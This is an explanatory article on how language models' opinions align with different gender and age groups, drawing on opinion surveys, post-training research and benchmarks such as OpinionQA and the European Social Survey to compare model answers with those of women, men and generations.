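# Aligning language models when values differ by gender and age

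## What it means for a model to agree more with one group than another

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions of opinion as readily as questions of fact. People disagree about many questions of opinion, and their views differ partly by gender and generation. Alignment, broadly, means getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values, so it matters whose values a model's answers resemble.

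Opinion on nuclear power, for example, differs by gender and age. In Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*, a survey of 5,085 American adults from spring 2025, 74% of men and 44% of women favoured building more nuclear plants. The gap between parties was smaller, with 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats in favour, and men were more supportive than women in both parties. In a newer Gallup poll, *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), two thirds of women and 38% of men opposed a nuclear plant in their own area, as did 59% of people aged 55 and over and 47% of those aged 18 to 34.

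Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the country should build more nuclear plants. If it says yes, it agrees with three in four men but fewer than half of women. It could instead present both sides, decline to answer, or guess who is asking and tailor its answer, but each of these is also a choice. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) point out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* that such questions have no correct answer to train a model towards, and that even a refusal conveys an opinion.

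### Measuring agreement

A group's opinion distribution on a question is the share of its members who give each answer. In the Pew survey, for example, 74% of men were in favour and 26% were opposed or undecided. A model also has an opinion distribution, whether or not it holds opinions in any deeper sense. Researchers measure it by asking the model the question many times and counting the answers, or by reading off the probability the model assigns to each option.

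The reference group is the people whose measured answers are compared with the model's, such as American women surveyed in spring 2025. "Women" alone is too vague, because differences between men and women vary by place. An earlier Pew Research Center survey found that the American pattern of men favouring nuclear power more than women do held in 18 of 20 places, but not in the other two.

To compare a model with a reference group, Santurkar and colleagues measure the distance between the two opinion distributions on each question and divide it by the largest possible distance. They subtract the result from 1 and average over all the questions, which gives an alignment score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Their distance measure accounts for the order of the answers, so "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. When a question has only two answers, the distance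 is the difference in the share choosing either one. A model that favours more nuclear plants in 90% of its answers therefore scores 0.84 against American men and 0.54 against American women. The difference, 0.30, is its differential alignment by gender on this question.

On this measure, the gap between a model's alignment with one group and its alignment with another cannot be larger than the difference between the two groups. For nuclear power the limit is 0.30 by gender and 0.17 by party. For coal mining, where Pew Research Center found a 50-point difference between Republicans and Democrats, it is 0.50 by party. A small gap over a long questionnaire may therefore mean only that women and men answered most of it similarly. A gap of zero does not imply a good fit either. A model that favours nuclear expansion in 59% of its answers, the national share, scores 0.85 against both women and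 men but does not match the views of either group.

Matching a group's views perfectly is not always desirable. Santurkar and colleagues offer their scores as a way for developers to examine models and warn against treating them as a target, because some groups hold views, such as racist ones, that no one should want a model to copy.

### How a model comes to favour some answers

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. People who wrote a lot about nuclear power influence the model more at this stage than people who wrote nothing about it. Post-training then shapes how the model answers people. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

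Next, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts which response people prefer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gives the usual formula. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that people prefer A is exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so it treats a split between women and men the same as a split among men. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

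It is still somewhat unclear which of these stages matters most. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced models' stances through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning largely set them. Later training on widely used comparison datasets changed them little, because the preferred and rejected responses in those datasets mostly express similar values. When the researchers built comparisons between responses with very different values, the later training could override the effects of fine-tuning.

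For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which the most common answers of two groups fell on opposite sides. They built eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the examples rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and used them to train three models of seven or eight billion parameters in five different ways. On questions the training had covered, the models favoured the larger group more than their data did, by 5 to 14 percentage points on average depending on the model and the pair of groups. For example, a 70–30 mixture tended to produce a model that sided with the larger group more than 70% of the time. On questions outside the training, the models leaned in the same direction but less strongly. Having the models reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration, but they still favoured the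 same group.

The groups in that experiment differed by party, education or religion, so the figures don't apply directly to gender or age. The training procedure works the same way for any pair of groups, but the number of questions an imbalance could affect would change, because Liu and colleagues kept only those where the two groups' most common answers differed. They also found that smaller models picked up a larger model's lean by training on its answers to mathematics problems and other ordinary tasks, even though the data contained no opinions.

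Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, contains some hard rules and a larger set of defaults that users can override, including the point of view from which the model writes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can lag behind the document, and argues that greater intelligence will not tell a model which trade-offs between values to make. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the rules around five values in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the new version that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A chatbot that guessed a user's gender and adjusted its view of reactors to match would come close to doing that.

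### Three forms of pluralism

If no single answer suits everyone, a developer has to decide how the model should handle the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible aims, and the nuclear question shows how much they differ.

Under Overton pluralism, the model presents the range of views that people reasonably hold. On nuclear plants, it would give the case for, the case against, and probably some positions in between. Supporters most often mention low-carbon power, and opponents most often mention safety. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Whether to build more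 reactors has no correct answer, but how many people a past reactor accident killed may have one, and then the model should just give it. The danger is false balance, where a fringe view gets the same space as a common one.

Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully represents a stated perspective or group when asked. A user might ask for the view of someone who puts climate first, or how an American woman over 65 would answer. The first request is fairly easy to honour, but the second has no single faithful answer because women divide 44 to 56 on the question. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering a model by broad attributes can encourage stereotyping.

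Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Asked a thousand times, it would favour nuclear expansion about 590 times if the population is American adults and about 440 times if it is American women. This suits a researcher using the model in place of survey respondents, but it is an odd way to treat a person who asks once and gets whichever answer comes up. Sorensen and colleagues also ask who the target population of a general chatbot would be, and leave the question open.

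The other two forms of pluralism share that last difficulty with distributional pluralism. A range of reasonable views depends on who judges them reasonable, and a faithful answer depends on whose views it is meant to reflect. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) therefore describe every pluralistic aim in two layers. The first is what the model should do, which is one of the three forms above. The second is whose preferences define success, which could be those of a whole population, a country or region compared with others, or a subgroup such as women or people under 30. They sorted 29 papers that were explicit about both layers into the resulting grid, placing some in more than one cell.

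| What the model should do | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present the range of views (Overton) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer from a stated perspective (steerable) | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Match how often people give each answer (distributional) | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The empty cell at the top right matters most for gender and age. Within the limits of their search, Wu and Bodhwani found no work that tests whether a model's overview of a debate includes the positions that a particular subgroup's members support. A chatbot may well list "both sides" of the nuclear power debate but leave out the objection that matters most to the women who oppose it, and none of the papers in the grid would have detected that omission.

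The second layer also matters because a good result for a whole population can hide poor results for the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani show this with an invented example, and the nuclear figures can illustrate it too. A model that favoured expansion 44% of the time when answering as a man and 74% when answering as a woman would have the sexes backwards, but its combined answers would still come to 59%, exactly the national share.

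Personalisation is a separate problem, because a system can predict what one user prefers without representing disagreement among many people. A system that reproduces the national split in opinion may still suit no particular user.

### How gender and age differ from party

Much of this field's vocabulary comes from work on political and national differences, and it suits gender and age less well. People choose a party at least partly for its opinions, but they don't belong to a gender or a generation for that reason. A model asked to answer as a Democrat can also draw on the party's published platform, while one asked to answer as a woman has only survey data or a stereotype to draw on.

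Women and men, and young and old people, live in the same families and vote for the same parties. A model could treat Republicans and Democrats even-handedly on nuclear power and still agree more with men than with women, because men and women differ on the issue within each party.

People change age group as they get older, so a gap between young and old in one survey may reflect their stage of life, or it may reflect a difference between cohorts (people born in the same span of years) that will persist as they age. Researchers cannot tell which from one survey. In either case, the membership of a group such as "people over 65" changes over time. Opinions can also shift faster than people age. Support for nuclear expansion, for example, rose 16 points between 2020 and 2025. The direction of an age gap can also depend on the question. Pew Research Center found that 75% of Republicans aged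 65 and over supported nuclear expansion, compared with 61% of those under 30, whereas older adults in the Gallup poll were more wary than younger ones of having a plant nearby.

People within each group also disagree with one another. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, guessing "man" for every American who favours more nuclear plants and "woman" for everyone else would be right about 65% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Guessing party from views on coal mining would be right about 75% of the time. The gender gap on nuclear power is wide, and on most questions gender is a weaker guide to opinion. This variety within groups seems to me the main reason for caution about any "women's view" or "young people's view" that a model produces.

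### Opinions, treatment and stereotypes

Differential alignment means that a model's opinions are closer to one group's than to another's. A chatbot that favours nuclear expansion, for example, gives an answer more common among men. Two other problems are easy to confuse with this. If the chatbot explained reactor safety carefully to men and vaguely to women, it would be treating its users unequally, which could happen even if its opinions were midway between those of men and women. If it made every nuclear engineer in its stories a man, it would be repeating a stereotype.

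Tests of opinions and tests of stereotypes give different results. Elle ran both on open reward models, using data gathered mostly in 2024. The opinion test compared the models' rewards with survey answers and ranked social groups by how well each model matched them. These rankings were fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would be an identical order). The models differed much more on stereotypes. On one test, two of them tended to pick the stereotyped answer, while two others tended to pick "unknown". Similarly, when Liu and colleagues changed their models' opinions, scores on three social-bias tests did not consistently change with them. Little bias on a stereotype test is therefore poor evidence that a model's opinions are equally close to women's and men's.

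The two problems overlap when someone asks a model to speak for a group, because a stereotype can then be mistaken for an opinion. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which the groups barely differ, because any gap a model produces between women and men on those questions does not reflect their actual opinions.

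## How far women and men, and young and old, disagree in surveys

On most political questions, American women and men give similar answers. Pew Research Center surveyed 9,895 adults in September 2019 for *In a Politically Polarized Era, Sharp Divides in Both Partisan Coalitions*, asking about 30 political values on subjects such as guns, race, immigration and foreign policy. The average gap was 39 percentage points between Republicans and Democrats, 17 between white and non-white adults, 14 between people who regularly attend religious services and those who don't, 10 between younger and older adults, and 6 between women and men.

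These averages also limit how much more closely a model can align with one group than another. If every question had two answers, a model's alignment scores for women and men could differ by at most 0.06 over this questionnaire. The limit would be 0.10 for age and 0.39 for party. A gender gap of 0.03 would therefore be half the maximum, even though it would look negligible.

### The issues that divide people most

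An average over 30 questions can hide a few wide gaps. Nuclear power is the clearest case for gender. In the Gallup poll about building a plant nearby, women and men differed by 29 points, compared with 19 points between the parties and 12 points between adults under 35 and those aged 55 and over.

Few issues follow that pattern, and most questions about gender itself do not. HuffPost (2017) reported on a Pew study in which women were 15 points more likely than men to say that the country had not gone far enough on gender equality, while Democrats were 43 points more likely than Republicans to say so. Views on abortion also differ more by party than by gender. In January 2026, 64% of women and 55% of men thought it should be legal in all or most cases, according to the Pew fact sheet *Public Opinion on Abortion* (Mitchell, 2026). The gap between adults under 30 and those 65 and over was also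 9 points, but the gap between the parties was 48 points, and the gap between white evangelical Protestants and people with no religion was 58.

Age divides people most on some newer moral questions. When Gallup (2026) asked in May whether changing one's gender is morally acceptable, 57% of adults under 35 and 24% of those aged 55 and over said yes, while women and men differed by only 4 points. The generations also disagree on foreign policy. In a February poll by Gallup (2026), 23% of adults under 35 and 49% of those aged 55 and over sympathised more with the Israelis than with the Palestinians. In Pew's 2019 survey, 48% of adults under 30 and 28% of those 50 and over said it would be acceptable for another country to match American military power, a 20-point gap that was nearly as wide as the 23-point gap between the parties.

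The table gives the gaps in percentage points. Surveys use different age bands, and comparing the youngest and oldest adults usually gives a wider gap than splitting the sample at age 50.

| Question | Women and men | Young and old | Democrats and Republicans | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 political values | 6 | 10 | 39 | Pew Research Center, 2019 |
| Opposes a nuclear plant nearby | 29 | 12 | 19 | Gallup, 2026 |
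| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 9 | 9 | 48 | Mitchell, 2026 |
| Changing one's gender is morally acceptable | 4 | 33 | 55 | Gallup, 2026 |
| Country has not gone far enough on gender equality | 15 | – | 43 | HuffPost, 2017 |

Some of the gender gap comes from party affiliation. Men are 12 points more likely than women to identify with the Republican Party, and women are 12 points more likely than men to identify with the Democrats, according to a Pew Research Center fact sheet. If women and men within each party agreed, this difference alone would produce a gender gap about 12% as large as the party gap. On a typical question in the 2019 survey, with a party gap of 39 points, that would be about 5 points (0.12 × 39), while the actual gender gap averaged 6. Party differences would account for about 6 points of the 9-point gender gap on abortion, but only 2 points of the 30-point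 gap on expanding nuclear power.

This does not explain why women and men disagree, since people may choose a party because of their opinions. But it suggests that a model that treats the parties evenly will come close to treating women and men evenly on most political questions. A separate check for gender is most useful on exceptions, such as nuclear power and whether significant obstacles still make it harder for women to get ahead. In 2019, half of Republican women said such obstacles remain, compared with 18% of Republican men. Among Democrats, 83% of women and 69% of men said so.

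### Young women and young men

In recent years many commentators have argued that young women are moving left politically while young men stay put or move right. Some trends among adults of all ages fit that account. Good Morning America reported that the 9-point gender gap on abortion is wider than at any time since 2007. The share of Republican men who see obstacles to women's progress fell from 23% in 2016 to 18% in 2019, while the share among Republican women barely changed, so the gap between them grew by about 5 points.

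Not all trends show a widening gap between women and men. Among Democrats, the share who see such obstacles rose by 9 points for both women and men, so the gap did not change. Pew Research Center's fact sheet describes the gender gap in party identification as fairly consistent in recent years. The gap between the parties on political values more than doubled between 1994 and 2019, while the gaps between other groups, including women and men, stayed about the same. On abortion, the gender gap has widened, but the party gap has widened far more, from 24 points in 2007 to 48 in 2026, Pew found.

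These figures are inconclusive because they divide people by gender or by age but not by both. Adults under 30 are roughly a fifth of American adults, so if the gap between young women and young men grew by 15 points and nothing else changed, the gap for all adults would grow by only about 3 points, which is easy to miss.

Small samples make it hard to check whether the gap between young women and young men is widening. A typical poll of 1,000 adults includes roughly 140 men and 140 women under 35. The difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 12 points, and weighting the sample makes it larger. Researchers can pool several years of polls to get more young people, but this blurs the trend they want to measure. I think a widening gap among the young is plausible on some issues, but these surveys do not establish a general one. Anyone testing a model for such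 a gap would need to compare younger women, younger men, older women and older men, because separate scores for gender and age would miss it.

### Age, period and cohort

Besides ageing and lasting differences between cohorts, events can shift everyone's opinion at once (a period effect). Researchers cannot fully separate the three, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year.

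Suppose support for a policy changes by *a* points for each year of age, *p* points for each calendar year and *c* points for each later year of birth. A single survey takes place in one year, so people who are a year older were born a year earlier. The difference it measures per year of age is therefore *a* − *c*.

Support for abortion was 9 points lower among Americans aged 65 and over than among those under 30, or roughly 0.2 points lower per year of age. Support might fall by 0.2 points with each year people age (*a* = −0.2, *c* = 0). Or it might be 0.2 points higher for each later birth year and not change as people age (*a* = 0, *c* = 0.2). A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, or between them and a mixture of the two.

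If ageing explains the whole gap, today's under-30s will be about 4 points less supportive in 2046, and national support need not change. If differences between cohorts explain it, today's under-30s will be as supportive then as they are now, and national support will rise as younger people replace older ones.

Repeated surveys alone cannot separate the effects of one additional year of age (*a*), calendar year (*p*) and birth year (*c*). If researchers follow people born in 1990 from one year to the next, age and calendar year both go up by one, so they measure *a* + *p*. If they compare 30-year-olds in successive years, calendar year and birth year both go up by one, so they measure *p* + *c*. Subtracting the second from the first gives *a* − *c*, which a single survey already provides. Adding any number to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* would predict exactly the same answers.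 To separate the three effects, researchers have to assume something from outside the data, for example that ageing has no effect on the opinion in question.

Abrupt changes are easier to interpret than steady trends. In 2025, Americans aged 35 to 54 sympathised more with the Israelis than with the Palestinians, by 45% to 33%. A year later, Gallup found that they sympathised more with the Palestinians, by 46% to 28%. Nineteen of the twenty birth years in that age band were the same in both polls, and everyone had aged by only a year, so neither ageing nor a change of generation can explain the swing. Some of it may be sampling noise, since the 2026 poll had 1,001 respondents (JNS, 2026), perhaps a third of them in this age band. But support for Israel has fallen in every age group since before October 2023, which points to a period effect.

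Other opinions have also changed quickly. The share of Americans who consider having a baby outside marriage morally acceptable fell from 70% in 2022 to 58% in 2026, according to Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues*. Acceptance of gambling fell by 13 points over the same period. Both changes are larger than the average gap between younger and older adults in Pew's 2019 survey. They are also evidence against the idea that each generation is more permissive than the last and that society will become more permissive as a result. Gallup notes that the long rise in acceptance of many behaviours has stopped.

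Age gaps predict future opinion poorly, as abortion shows. Although younger people replaced older ones over three decades, support for legal abortion was the same in 2026 as in 1995, at 60%, after falling to 47% in 2009. The polls changed from telephone to online during that period.

This matters when people use a model for years after its developer collected the training data. Suppose the developer checks in 2026 that the model can represent the views of Americans over 65. If the gap between young and old comes from ageing, that check will still be roughly valid in 2036. If it comes from cohort, the over-65s of 2036 will think more like people who are now over 55. If events have changed everyone's views, the model will be out of date for every age group. For example, a model matched to the views of 35-to-54-year-olds on the Middle East in 2025 would have been out of date within a year. A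 developer should therefore record the survey year and the birth years behind any age group, and repeat the comparison with new surveys.

### What people ask of an AI system

Political surveys cover subjects that people discuss with chatbots, but women and men, or young and old, may also want the chatbot itself to behave differently. Some of the best evidence on this is in PRISM, a dataset collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries. All were English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. They described in two to five sentences how an AI model should always behave, and talked with real models.

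Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these descriptions into categories of values. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, followed by a helpful and friendly manner at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each. No value was requested by a majority, so there was no majority view to divide along gender lines.

The researchers then used regression to see which personal traits were associated with asking for each value, holding the other traits constant. The traits included gender, age, education, employment, marital status, region of the world and experience with language models, but not political party. For each value, the researchers coded a respondent as 1 if they asked for it and 0 otherwise, so a coefficient of −0.10 means a group was 10 percentage points less likely to ask for it.

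Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for a helpful, friendly manner (β = −0.125, standard error 0.024). Since 23% of the whole sample asked for it, that means very roughly 17% of men and 29% of women did. Men were also 5.6 points less likely to ask for politeness and 4.1 points less likely to ask for creativity and curiosity. The differences between women and men on truthfulness, usefulness and ease of understanding were small enough to be due to chance.

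With minor exceptions, answers differed little by age. No age group differed from 18-to-24-year-olds by more than 5 points in asking for friendliness, and none of those differences was statistically significant. However, people aged 35 to 44 were 8 points more likely to ask for careful, critical reasoning, and people aged 25 to 34 were 5 points more likely to want a model they could customise.

Education and region often mattered at least as much as gender. People with a graduate or professional degree were 8.8 points less likely to ask for friendliness and 11.2 points less likely to ask for politeness, twice the gender gap for politeness. People from Germanic Europe were 21.4 points more likely to ask for careful reasoning.

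Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale present these results as hypotheses for others to test. They made no predictions in advance and ran regressions for 13 values. For each value, they used LASSO, which shrinks weak predictors towards zero, to decide which categories to merge. They then fitted an ordinary linear regression to the same answers. Choosing and testing categories on the same data makes chance patterns look more reliable than they are. The friendliness estimate is more than five times its standard error and would remain significant after a strict correction for 13 tests, but the politeness result (p = 0.019) would not.

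The categories are also somewhat uncertain. One researcher coded all the answers and a second coded a tenth of them. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They interpreted several categories differently, including friendliness, which covers everything from "kind" to "loving". Random coding errors would tend to hide a gender gap rather than create one. A false gap would be more likely if women and men used different words for the same wish and the coder recognised only one group's words.

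The larger problem is that the question didn't ask about each value directly. The answers averaged 40 words, so people wrote down whatever came to mind first. A man who didn't mention politeness may want it just as much but take it for granted, since chatbots are already polite. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that the gender differences might not reappear with direct questions. What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. When the researchers checked 50 of the PRISM conversations for accuracy, they found two in which the participant had picked the response with the most mistakes.

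### Safety and fairness in Germany and the United States

Direct questions give different results. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans rated how important four features would be to them in choosing an AI service, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The features were accuracy, safety measures against illegal or harmful content, efforts to reduce bias, and the promotion of an aspirational view of society. Both samples came from online panels in March 2024, with quotas for gender and age in both countries, for party in the United States, and for region in Germany.

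The table shows how many points each trait moved the rating on the 7-point scale, with data from the two countries combined. The researchers held the other traits constant, along with education, use of AI, support for free speech and left–right political orientation. The party column compares supporters of the Democrats or the German Greens with everyone else.

| Feature | Women, compared with men | Each extra year of age | Democrats or Greens | Americans, compared with Germans |
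|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Safety | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Reducing bias | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Aspirational view of society | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Women rated safety half a point higher than men did, about twice the difference by party. This comparison somewhat understates the political difference, because the regression includes political orientation as a separate variable. Moving from the conservative to the liberal end of that scale adds about 0.3 points to the party difference, which makes the full political difference about the same size as the gender difference.

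The age figures are small because they are per year of age. A difference of 0.02 points per year comes to about 0.8 points between people 40 years apart in age, which is more than the gap between women and men, although rounding in the yearly figure makes this approximate. Older people wanted more safety measures than younger people did. The survey took place only once, so this difference could reflect either age or generation.

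Together, these traits explained less than 7% of the variation in safety ratings. Women and men both wanted safety but differed in how strongly they wanted it. The average rating for safety was 5.65 in the United States and 5.29 in Germany.

The gender gap was larger in the United States than in Germany. On safety, it was 0.69 points in the United States and 0.29 in Germany. On reducing bias, it was 0.53 in the United States and 0.11 in Germany, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that women care more about safeguards because they face more harm online, but they did not measure anyone's experience of it. That explanation would also have to account for why the gap is so much smaller in Germany.

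Differences in experience with AI may also contribute to the gender gap. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews earlier surveys in which women were more worried than men about AI and slower to adopt it, and in which men aged 18 to 44 were the most likely to use language models regularly. But the gender gap remained when Jungherr and Rauchfleisch controlled for how often people used AI. In the American sample, use of AI had no clear relationship with safety ratings.

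The two studies had different results on gender and safety. In PRISM, 21% of people asked for AI to keep people from harm, and men were about as likely to do so as women. Age made little difference in PRISM but a substantial one in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's ratings. The studies used different samples and asked different questions. PRISM recorded what people thought to mention, while Jungherr and Rauchfleisch recorded how much people valued something once they were reminded of it. Women and men may think of safety equally often but weigh it differently. A developer who relied only on open answers would see a gender difference mainly in the manner people want from a model, and could miss the difference in how much protection they want.

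## Comparing models' survey answers with those of women, men and age groups

Researchers can compare a model's opinions with people's by giving it a questionnaire that thousands of people have already answered. On these tests, models match women and men almost equally well, while the gaps between religious groups, income groups and countries are several times larger. Results for age are less consistent, partly because models differ and partly because researchers use different scoring methods.

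### Scoring a model's answers

Santurkar and colleagues built an early test of this kind, OpinionQA, from 15 surveys that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to personal relationships, along with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

The researchers show a model one question at a time, with a letter beside each answer. They record the probability that the model's next word will be "A", "B" and so on, ignore anything else it might write, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 100%. This gives the model's opinion distribution. They weight each reference group's survey answers to correct for people the survey reached too rarely. They compare refusals to answer separately because these don't fall on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

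Suppose women, men and a model answer an invented question about how much they trust scientists as follows.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Men | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Model | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |

OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. To match women's answers, 20% of the model's answers must move up one step from "a fair amount" to "a great deal". Another 20% must move down one step to "not too much", and 10% must then move from there to "not at all". The distance is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5 steps. For men, it is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 steps. With four answers, the largest possible distance is three steps, so the alignment scores are 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83 for women and 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.80 for men.

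Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, score individual people instead. They put each question to a model 20 times and keep its most common answer, which in this example would be "a fair amount". For each person, they count the steps between that answer and the person's own, divide by the number of possible answers and subtract the result from 1. A woman who trusts scientists a great deal is one step away, so she scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average score is 0.80 for women and 0.775 for men. An appendix refers to the range of the scale instead of the number of answers. Dividing by the range would make the gaps 10% to 25% larger, depending on the length of the scale.

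A model that gave each answer as often as women did would get a perfect 1 on OpinionQA's score but only 0.75 on the person-level score. The second score would be lower because the model's most common answer would be "a great deal", and most women chose something else.

The person-level score also depends on how much a group's members disagree. In this example, no answer would bring the model closer to either women or men than "a fair amount" does. The score for men is still lower because their answers are more spread out. The score can therefore differ between groups even when no other answer would suit either group better.

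### Women and men

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. The newest OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.697 when its answers were compared with men's and 0.701 when compared with women's, a gap of 0.004. Its scores ranged from 0.661 for very conservative Americans to 0.721 for liberals, a gap 15 times as large. It scored 0.679 for Republicans and 0.718 for Democrats.

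For Pew's 30 political values, the largest possible gap is 0.06 by gender and 0.39 by party. The model's gender gap is about 7% of the gender limit, and its party gap is about 10% of the party limit. OpinionQA's questions are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model's lean by gender was not negligible relative to the largest lean possible.

Party affiliation could account for that lean. The 12-point difference between women and men in affiliation would by itself produce a gender gap of about 0.005, slightly more than the actual gap. Party affiliation would not explain the results for the four base models, which had not gone through post-training and were all slightly closer to men, by 0.003 to 0.010. Of the five post-trained models, two were closer to women, two to men, and one was equally close to both.

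Wightman, Bied and De Bie compared much newer models with a much larger sample of people. They used the 2023–24 wave of the European Social Survey, which covered 50,116 people aged 15 and over in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose 47 questions about values and opinions, including 21 short descriptions of a person that respondents compare with themselves. Other questions concern trust, climate change, income inequality, gay rights and gender equality. The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The main comparison covers only the questions every model answered.

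On average across the ten models, women scored 0.0095 higher than men. On a five-point scale, a gap of about that size would result if one woman in 20 moved one step closer to the model's answer on every question. Nine of the models were closer to women, and Claude Opus 4.7 was very slightly closer to men.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gender equality and gay rights may explain the difference. The survey asked, for example, whether businesses should be fined for paying men more than women for the same work, and how often women get easily offended. Most models either declined to answer such questions or answered in favour of equality. The explanation is plausible because a few questions could produce the whole gap. If seven did, women's answers to them would need to be only about 0.3 points closer than men's to the models' answers on a five-point scale. Recalculating the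 gap without those questions would test the explanation.

A third comparison covers people around the world. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) gave four models 68 questions from the World Values Survey, which 51,130 women and 45,995 men had answered between 2017 and 2022. For each answer a model gave, they took the natural logarithm of the share of men who chose it divided by the share of women who did. A negative result means the answer was more common among women. For example, if 40% of men and 42% of women gave the model's answer, the result would be about −0.05.

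The averages ranged from −0.014 for Qwen2.5-7B to −0.047 for GPT-4o-mini, meaning that the models' answers were typically 1% to 5% more common among women than among men, in relative terms. Only GPT-4o-mini's result was statistically significant (p = 0.003). Of its 68 answers, the number leaning towards women exceeded the number leaning towards men by 19.

This weak lean would probably be even weaker across the whole survey, because Zhang, Mao and Cambria chose the two sections of the questionnaire on which women and men differed most. Like Wightman and colleagues, they link the lean to progressive answers. All four models took a more permissive view of abortion than the average respondent, and women worldwide were also more permissive than men.

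In both the European and World Values Survey studies, newer models were slightly closer to women on average, though not every model was. The older post-trained models in OpinionQA showed no consistent lean. Larger gaps on individual questions can also cancel out in the average. For example, a model could be closer to men by 0.30 on nuclear power and closer to women by 0.03 on each of ten other questions, and its overall gap would be zero. Similarly, text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall in OpinionQA but aligned with conservatives on religion.

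### Religion, income and country

In the European study, the gender gap was smaller than the gaps by religion, income and country. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, the largest gap between religious groups and more than five times the gender gap. People most comfortable with their household income scored 0.0385 higher than those least comfortable, and Swedes scored 0.0896 higher than Bulgarians. Models also matched people with more education better than people with less.

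The table shows these gaps alongside those for two OpenAI models in OpinionQA. The older model, davinci, is a base model, and text-davinci-003 is post-trained. Except for gender, each figure is the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups. The two studies use different scores, questions and groups, so the figures are best compared within a column.

| Gap in alignment score | davinci, United States | text-davinci-003, United States | Ten models, Europe |
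|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | −0.003 | 0.004 | 0.0095 |
| Age or generation | 0.025 | 0.006 | Varies by model |
| Income | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.0385 |
| Religion | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.051 |
| Political ideology | 0.024 | 0.060 | – |
| Country | – | – | 0.0896 |

Comparing the best-matched and worst-matched groups exaggerates the importance of traits with many categories. Among 30 countries, some are likely to be far from the average, whereas gender had only two categories in this analysis. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, allows a fairer comparison. For gender, it is about 0.005, assuming equal numbers of women and men, whose scores were 0.0095 apart. For countries, it was between 0.017 and 0.032 depending on the model, or roughly five times as large for a typical model. Country therefore still matters far more than gender, but by less than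 the ninefold difference between their widest gaps suggests.

Differences in countries' populations, such as how educated or religious they are, seem to explain little of the country gaps. Wightman and colleagues weighted each country's respondents so that its mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits resembled the whole sample's, and the gaps barely shrank. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, at least as much as all 15 personal traits put together.

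They also tested whether combinations of traits mattered, such as being both young and female. For every language model except Mistral Large, a statistical model that could detect combinations predicted people's scores little better than one that only added up the effect of each trait. The small gender gap is therefore unlikely to hide a large one among young people, at least when averaged over all these questions. There could still be a gap between young women and young men on a few questions.

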